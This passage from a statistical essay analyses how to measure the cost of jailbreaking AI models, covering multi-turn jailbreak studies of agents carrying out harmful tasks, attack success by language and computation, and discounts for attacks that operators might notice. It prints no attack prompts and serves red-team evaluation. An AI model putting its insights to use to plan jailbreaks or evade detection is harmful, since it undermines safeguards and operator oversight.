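Even with perfect estimates, reaching the frontier requires knowing which model to choose for each task. Suppose one model costs $2 per success on the first task and $100 on the second, while another has these costs reversed. The frontier is $2, but an attacker who used either model alone would pay $51 on average. Picking a model at random for each attempt would cost $3.92, almost double the frontier.

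### The same dispute in cost-effectiveness analysis

Health economists debated whether to use the ratio of means or the mean of ratios long before AI evaluators did. They were estimating the cost of a unit of health, such as a year of life, from models with uncertain costs and effects. In *Estimating CE Ratios under Second-order Uncertainty*, Stinnett and Paltiel (1997) firmly favored the ratio of means. They argued that it follows from the foundations of cost-effectiveness analysis, while the mean of ratios is internally inconsistent and can lead to inefficient choices.

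The two-task example shows one such inconsistency. Averaging dollars per success gives $51, while averaging successes per dollar gives 0.255, or $3.92 per success. Inverting the ratio should not change the answer, and it does not change a ratio of means.

Choosing an attack tool by its mean of ratios can waste money. Suppose a second tool costs $1 per attempt and succeeds with probability 0.04 on each task. Its mean of ratios is $25, compared with $51 for the original tool. But if an attacker splits $100 evenly between the two tasks, the original tool yields 25.5 successes on average and the second tool only four.

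The same two tools also provide the best argument for the mean of ratios. An attacker who has to complete both tasks would pay $102 with the original tool and $50 with the new one. The new tool is correctly ranked as cheaper by the mean of ratios, but not by the pooled cost of one attempt per task. The ratio of means suits a fixed budget that the attacker can spend on whatever succeeds, while the mean of ratios suits a fixed list of tasks that must all be completed. Stinnett and Paltiel's conclusion is convincing for a health service with a limited budget, but it does not establish which average to use for an attacker who must complete every task on a list.

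Members of the Effective Altruism Forum had a similar argument over the post *Probability distributions of Cost-Effectiveness can be misleading*. It describes a $10,000 project that is equally likely to save 1, 100 or 199 lives. The mean of the three possible costs per life is about $3,400, but someone who funded hundreds of such projects would pay about $100 per life, which is the mean cost divided by the mean number of lives saved. The author originally concluded that this ratio of means was the right measure.

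Commenters objected that donors usually have a fixed budget, and in late 2023 the author changed the conclusion. In the revised post's example, a project saves one life each time it runs and costs $10, $1,000 or $1,990 with equal probability. The ratio of means is $1,000 per life. But a donor who spends $6,000 repeating the project would save 600, 6 or about 3 lives, depending on the price. The average is about 203 lives, or about $30 each. The author now usually prefers the average effect per dollar. If the donor instead funds two projects at each price, the $6,000 saves six lives at $1,000 each, which matches the ratio of means.

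One commenter traced the disagreement to two kinds of uncertainty. If results vary randomly between projects, the ratio of means is right because funding many projects averages out the variation. Averaging doesn't help with a single project whose result is fixed but unknown, since repeating it gives the same result each time. An attacker with only one target of unknown difficulty faces this second kind of uncertainty.

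The average effect per dollar is a poor measure for an attacker who values only the first success, because it counts every later success as further benefit. Spending $100 on one of the two tasks, chosen at random, yields 25.5 successes on average, but the chance of at least one success is 82%.

Health economists also compare two options by dividing the difference in average cost by the difference in average effect. This helps when a stronger model solves tasks that a cheaper one cannot. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0*, the cost per solved task was $19 for Hunyuan hy4 and $838 for GPT-6 Astra. The total costs of $285 and $30,581 imply about 15 and 36 solved tasks out of 77, so each additional task that Astra solved cost roughly $1,400. This is the relevant figure for someone deciding whether to pay for the stronger model, and neither pooled figure shows it.

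*A Tutorial on Net Benefit Regression for Real-World Cost-Effectiveness Analysis* instead recommends assigning a value to each unit of effect and subtracting the cost, which makes the choice of average unnecessary. If a success is worth $10, one attempt has an expected net benefit of $4.00 on the easy task and −$0.90 on the hard one, for an average of $1.55. Pooling gives the same result. However, as with the profit per smart contract, the evaluator first has to decide what a success is worth.

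## Time to first jailbreak: measures that avoid dividing by successes

Net benefit avoids dividing by the number of successes, but the evaluator must assign a value to each success. In 2026, researchers proposed several measures that require neither the division nor the assigned value. Most of them record how much effort an attack takes before it first works, and average this over a fixed number of requests. The average is usually finite even when a test has few or no successes.

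### Ten strategies per prompt

*Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents would carry out harmful tasks over a conversation of several turns. The test used 44 tasks from the AgentHarm benchmark, each in four wordings, for 176 prompts. An automated attacker called STING tried up to ten strategies on each prompt, where each strategy was a plan divided into phases, with at most ten turns to complete them. If the agent completed every phase, the prompt counted as jailbroken and STING moved on to the next prompt.

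The paper's main result is on the AgentHarm Score, which measures how much of a harmful task the agent carried out. Qwen3-Next scored 35.1% with a single prompt and 72.7% with STING, while GPT-5.1 rose from 24.3% to 34.1%. Part of the increase comes from retrying, because STING's score is the best of up to ten strategies and the single prompt gets one try.

To measure speed as well as success, Talokar and colleagues borrowed survival analysis from medicine. Medical researchers follow patients until an event such as death, but a study usually ends before every patient has had it. The remaining patients are censored, meaning the researchers know only that their survival time is longer than the follow-up. In the STING test, the event is the first jailbreak, time is the number of strategies tried, and a prompt is censored at ten if all ten strategies fail. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) had already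 applied survival analysis to adversarial conversations, with the model's first wrong answer as the event.

The discovery curve shows the share of prompts jailbroken within one strategy, within two, and so on up to ten. Its last point is the ASR. Talokar and colleagues estimate it with the Kaplan–Meier method, which multiplies the shares of remaining prompts that survive each strategy. Suppose the first strategy jailbreaks 20 of 100 prompts and the second jailbreaks 16 of the remaining 80. The surviving share is 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%, the same as counting the 64 prompts left.

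The method is useful when some prompts leave the test early. If the evaluator had money to try a second strategy on only 40 of the 80 prompts, and it jailbroke 8 of those, counting would give 28 jailbreaks in 100 and a surviving share of 72%. Kaplan–Meier would still give 0.8 × 32/40 = 64%, provided that the 40 untested prompts are typical of the 80. In the STING test, all ten strategies were tried on every censored prompt, so the method gives the same answer as counting.

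A discovery curve estimates how likely an attacker with one target and a limited budget is to succeed, without assuming a constant success probability. It can also suggest when to give up. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), an automated attack succeeded 477 times against Claude Fable 5, and 247 of those successes came at the first step. The study concludes that further steps bring diminishing returns, but those counts alone do not show that later steps are less likely to work. If every step had a 50% chance of success, about half of the successes would still come at the first step, because fewer attacks would be running at the second. The evaluator needs the hazard, which is the chance that a step succeeds given that all earlier steps failed.

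### One number for the curve

Talokar and colleagues summarise each discovery curve by the sum of its ten heights, which they call Restricted Mean Jailbreak Discovery (RMJD). A prompt scores 10 if it is first jailbroken by the first strategy, 9 if by the second, and so on down to 1 for the tenth, or 0 if it is never jailbroken. RMJD is the average score across prompts, so a higher value means more or earlier jailbreaks.

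Because RMJD combines speed and success, very different results can have the same value. Suppose the first of ten strategies jailbreaks 10% of prompts and the other nine all fail on the rest. RMJD is 1, and the attacker tries an average of (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 10)/0.1 = 91 strategies per jailbreak. If the tenth strategy is instead the first to work on every prompt, RMJD is again 1, but the attacker tries 10 strategies per jailbreak.

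A reader who has both RMJD and the ASR can recover the price in strategies:

strategies per jailbreak = (10 + ASR − RMJD) / ASR

The ASR alone gives only a range for the price. The price is lowest if every success came on the first strategy and highest if every success came on the tenth. The table shows both limits for the English prompts.

| Target model | ASR | Possible RMJD | Strategies per jailbreak |
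|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 85% | 0.85 to 8.5 | 3 to 12 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68% | 0.68 to 6.8 | 6 to 15 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 60% | 0.60 to 6.0 | 8 to 17 |
| GPT-5.1 | 44% | 0.44 to 4.4 | 14 to 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 0.29 to 2.9 | 26 to 35 |

The measured RMJD values rank the models in the same order as this table. Sampling error aside, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most expensive to jailbreak regardless of when the successes occurred.

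The sampling error is probably larger than the paper's margins. The margin for Qwen3-Next's ASR is ±5.1 percentage points, about what 176 independent prompts would give. If the four wordings of a task always succeeded or failed together, there would be only 44 independent results and the margin would be about ±10.5 points.

A strategy is also a poor unit of cost, because it can take up to ten turns and its quality depends on the model that writes it. Talokar and colleagues first weakened STING's other components, which had little effect. When they then replaced Gemini 3 Pro with a weaker planner as well, the average AgentHarm Score fell to 58.8%, compared with 69.7% for the original setup. Ten strategies from one attacker are therefore not worth the same as ten from another, and RMJD does not measure what either set costs.

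### Comparing languages by hazard

Talokar and colleagues also ran STING in six other languages on three of the models. They used a Cox model, which assumes that a change of language multiplies the hazard of every strategy by the same factor, called the hazard ratio. They compared languages within each task, so differences in difficulty between tasks do not distort the comparison.

Hazard ratios can show a difference that is barely visible in the ASR. On Qwen3-Next, the ASR was 85% in English and 80% in Telugu, which are close because most prompts succeeded within ten strategies in either language. The hazard ratio for Telugu relative to English had a 95% interval of 0.44 to 0.74. If the hazard is constant, the expected number of strategies is 1 divided by the hazard, so a jailbreak in Telugu takes between 1.4 and 2.3 times as many strategies as one in English. This gives a relative cost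 without a dollar figure, assuming a constant multiplier. The lower hazard is not a sign of better safeguards, since Talokar and colleagues attribute it mainly to the agent's clumsier use of tools in Telugu.

They also warn that an attacker who can switch languages is more dangerous. GPT-5.1 had an ASR of at most 53% in any single language, but 77% of prompts succeeded in at least one of the seven languages. The 77% figure is based on up to 70 strategies per prompt instead of ten, so a fair test of switching would compare it with 70 strategies in one language.

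### The restricted mean

RMJD is a variant of the restricted mean, which medical statisticians use because censoring often makes the ordinary mean impossible to estimate. Royston and Parmar (2013), in *Restricted mean survival time*, describe it as the average survival up to a chosen time. Patients who survive past that time count as if they had died then. *Pitfall in the Design and Analysis of Comparative Oncology Trials* discusses a breast cancer trial in which the ten-year restricted means were 107 months on one treatment and 101 on the other.

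For attacks, the restricted mean is the average effort spent on a request up to the first success or the attempt cap, whichever comes first. With early stopping, this average is the numerator of the cost per success. Like the profit per smart contract scanned, the restricted mean divides by a number fixed in advance, so it is always finite and has no ratio bias.

It is not the price of a success, however. If each attempt succeeds with probability 0.01 and the cap is 100 attempts, the restricted mean is

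(1 − 0.99^100) / 0.01 ≈ 63 attempts

while the long-run cost per success is 100 attempts. The attacker spends 63 attempts per request on average but succeeds on only 63% of requests, and 63 divided by 0.63 is 100.

The difference grows as the target becomes harder to attack.

| Success probability | Long-run cost per success | Restricted mean, cap of 100 | Restricted mean, cap of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
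| 0.1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 63 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 95 | 632 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 99.5 | 952 |
| 0 | infinite | 100 | 1,000 |

With a cap of 100, a target a hundred times harder to attack than the one in the second row has a restricted mean only 57% higher. The same compression appears in the TRACE results, where the defence slightly more than doubled the average effort per request against the ICON attack but multiplied the cost per jailbreak by about 122.

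The compression also makes the restricted mean look more precise than it is. With 120 requests, a success probability of 0.01 and a cap of 100, the restricted mean has a relative standard error of about 5%, compared with 11% for the cost per success. But if the success probability fell by 10%, the restricted mean would rise by only 4%, while the cost per success would rise by 11%. The smaller standard error does not help an evaluator tell a stronger defence from a weaker one.

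The restricted mean is finite even when no attack succeeds, but the usual standard error then understates its uncertainty. If all 120 requests withstand 100 attempts, every observation is 100 and the estimated standard error is zero. By the rule of three, the evaluator can instead be 95% confident that at most about 2.5% of such requests would be jailbroken within 100 attempts. Each of those would lower the total by at most 99 attempts, so the restricted mean is at least about 97.6.

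Medical researchers have long debated how to choose the cut-off. *Pitfall in the Design and Analysis of Comparative Oncology Trials* acknowledges that conclusions can depend on it and suggests repeating the analysis with several values. *Comparative effectiveness research with average hazard for censored time-to-event outcomes* advises matching it to the question and ideally fixing it in advance. For example, an evaluator could set the cut-off at the number of attempts a provider normally allows before suspending an account. The restricted mean would then be the average effort of an attacker who faces that limit.

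The average hazard in that paper's title is the share of patients who have the event by the cut-off, divided by the restricted mean. For attacks with early stopping, this is the ASR divided by the average number of attempts, which is the reciprocal of the cost per success. It is zero instead of infinite when nothing succeeds, but it still depends on the cap when requests differ in difficulty.

### Success rate against computation

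Counting attempts ignores how much computation each one takes. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) instead counts floating-point operations (FLOPs), the arithmetic steps a computer performs. The study tested ten models with three attacks that require very different amounts of computation. GCG uses the target's internal gradients, PAIR has a second model revise the prompt, and JailBroken fills in fixed templates. Each attack had at most ten steps per request and stopped at the first success. The study used 200 requests from one benchmark and 100 from another, and repeated each test with ten random seeds.

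The risk-compute curve plots the attack success rate (ASR) against the average computation per request, with one point for each cap. Because of the cap, this average is a restricted mean. The main summary is the computation at which the ASR first reaches 50%. The table gives it for the larger benchmark in TFLOPs, or trillions of operations.

| Model | GCG | PAIR | JailBroken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu3 8B, before safety training | 59.3 | 11.2 | 9.2 |
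| Tulu3 8B, trained on example answers | never | never | 52.4 |
| Tulu3 8B, then trained on preferences | 521.2 | 79.9 | 40.9 |
| Tulu3 8B, then trained by reinforcement learning | 503.6 | 72.4 | 25.7 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 20.0 | 15.5 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 399.7 | 38.9 | 22.8 |
| Qwen3 4B | never | 31.3 | 21.2 |
| Qwen3 4B with safety training | 189.0 | 44.8 | 24.5 |

Tulu3 was hardest to jailbreak when trained only on example answers, and each later training stage lowered the computation needed. Safety training on Qwen3 4B raised the computation needed for PAIR and JailBroken, but it also raised GCG's ASR from 36% to 67%. On the safety-trained model, the computation needed for JailBroken differed by a factor of about five between categories of harm.

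Ehghaghi and colleagues find that larger models resist GCG better. Between the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models, the attack's computation grew 20-fold and the ASR after ten steps fell from 99% to 73%. But the largest model has about 15 times as many parameters, so running it takes about 15 times as many FLOPs, which accounts for most of the 20-fold increase. Similarly, in the FAR.AI comparison, Gemini was more expensive to jailbreak than Grok partly because each candidate cost more to test.

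The curve shows how success changes as the attacker spends more, which a single cost per success cannot. Dividing a point's horizontal position by its height gives the cost per success at that cap. If every step has the same cost and the same chance of success, the curve is a straight line from the origin. If the curve flattens, later steps are producing fewer successes. For GCG attacks developed on a small open model and used on Qwen3 8B, the ASR levelled off at 15%, and further computation only raised the cost per success.

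The horizontal axis shows the average amount attackers spend, which can be less than the budget an attacker needs. Suppose each step costs 1 and succeeds with probability 0.1. An attacker needs a budget of 7 for a 52% chance of success, but average spending is only 5.2 because some attackers succeed early and stop. The curve therefore plots 52% at 5.2.

The 50% threshold also causes problems when a model barely reaches it. Under JailBroken, the Tulu3 version trained on example answers had an average ASR of 50% over ten seeds, so some seeds probably ended just below the threshold, where the measure is infinite. If the 52.4 is an average over seeds, it must exclude those seeds, which makes the model look easier to jailbreak than it was. Dropping evaluations with no successes causes the same bias.

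The absolute numbers are also doubtful. Ehghaghi and colleagues say their totals include the judge's computation. The judge is a model with 8 billion parameters that reads at least 1,800 tokens per response on average. But by their own formula, one judgement takes about 29 TFLOPs, more than many of the totals in the table. Counting the judge in full would make the attacks that use little computation look more like those that use a lot.

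Even a correct FLOP count would not show whether an attacker can afford the attack. Ehghaghi and colleagues note that converting FLOPs to dollars depends on hardware and contracts. They report that a GCG run on 200 requests took about 3 to 10 GPU-hours. At an assumed $1 per GPU-hour, that is 1.5 to 5 cents per request, so almost anyone could afford the most expensive attack in the study. An attacker who uses a closed model pays the provider's token prices instead, which may not be proportional to the computation used.

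### Discounting slow successes

Menon and Cheng's adjusted ASR deducts more from a success the more steps it took, because every extra call to the target gives its operator another chance to notice the attack. The deduction grows with the square of the share of the step budget used. Failures score zero, and the average over all requests is always finite and free of ratio bias.

The deduction is at most 0.2, so each success scores between 0.8 and 1, and the adjusted score is never more than 20% below the plain ASR. On the Zephyr model, the single-step attack PAP had an ASR of 60.8%, and PAIR, which used all 20 steps, had 60%. PAP needed about 1.6 calls per success and PAIR about 33, a 20-fold difference, but their adjusted scores were 60.8% and 48%.

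The score also leaves out the cost of failures, which made up about 99% of the expected cost in Irregular's two challenges. And the score depends on the maximum number of steps. A success after 25 extra steps scores 0.95 if the maximum is 50 and 0.998 if it is 250, though the operator has had the same number of chances to notice it in both cases.

An evaluator can use the two rates to estimate when the successes came. GCG's scores fell by 7.0 to 8.7 percentage points, which implies its successes typically came 86% to 90% of the way through its 250 steps. Reporting the average number of steps would be simpler and more informative.

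If detection is the main concern, the discount could be based on an estimated detection rate. Suppose each extra call had an independent 5% chance of ending the attack. An attack that needed 19 extra calls would go undetected with probability 0.95^19, or 38%. PAIR's success rate on Zephyr would then fall from 60% to about 23%, while PAP's would not change. The 5% is only an illustration, because Menon and Cheng leave the effectiveness of real detection systems to future work. A measured rate would tie the discount to the chance of detection, which the 0.2 does not do.
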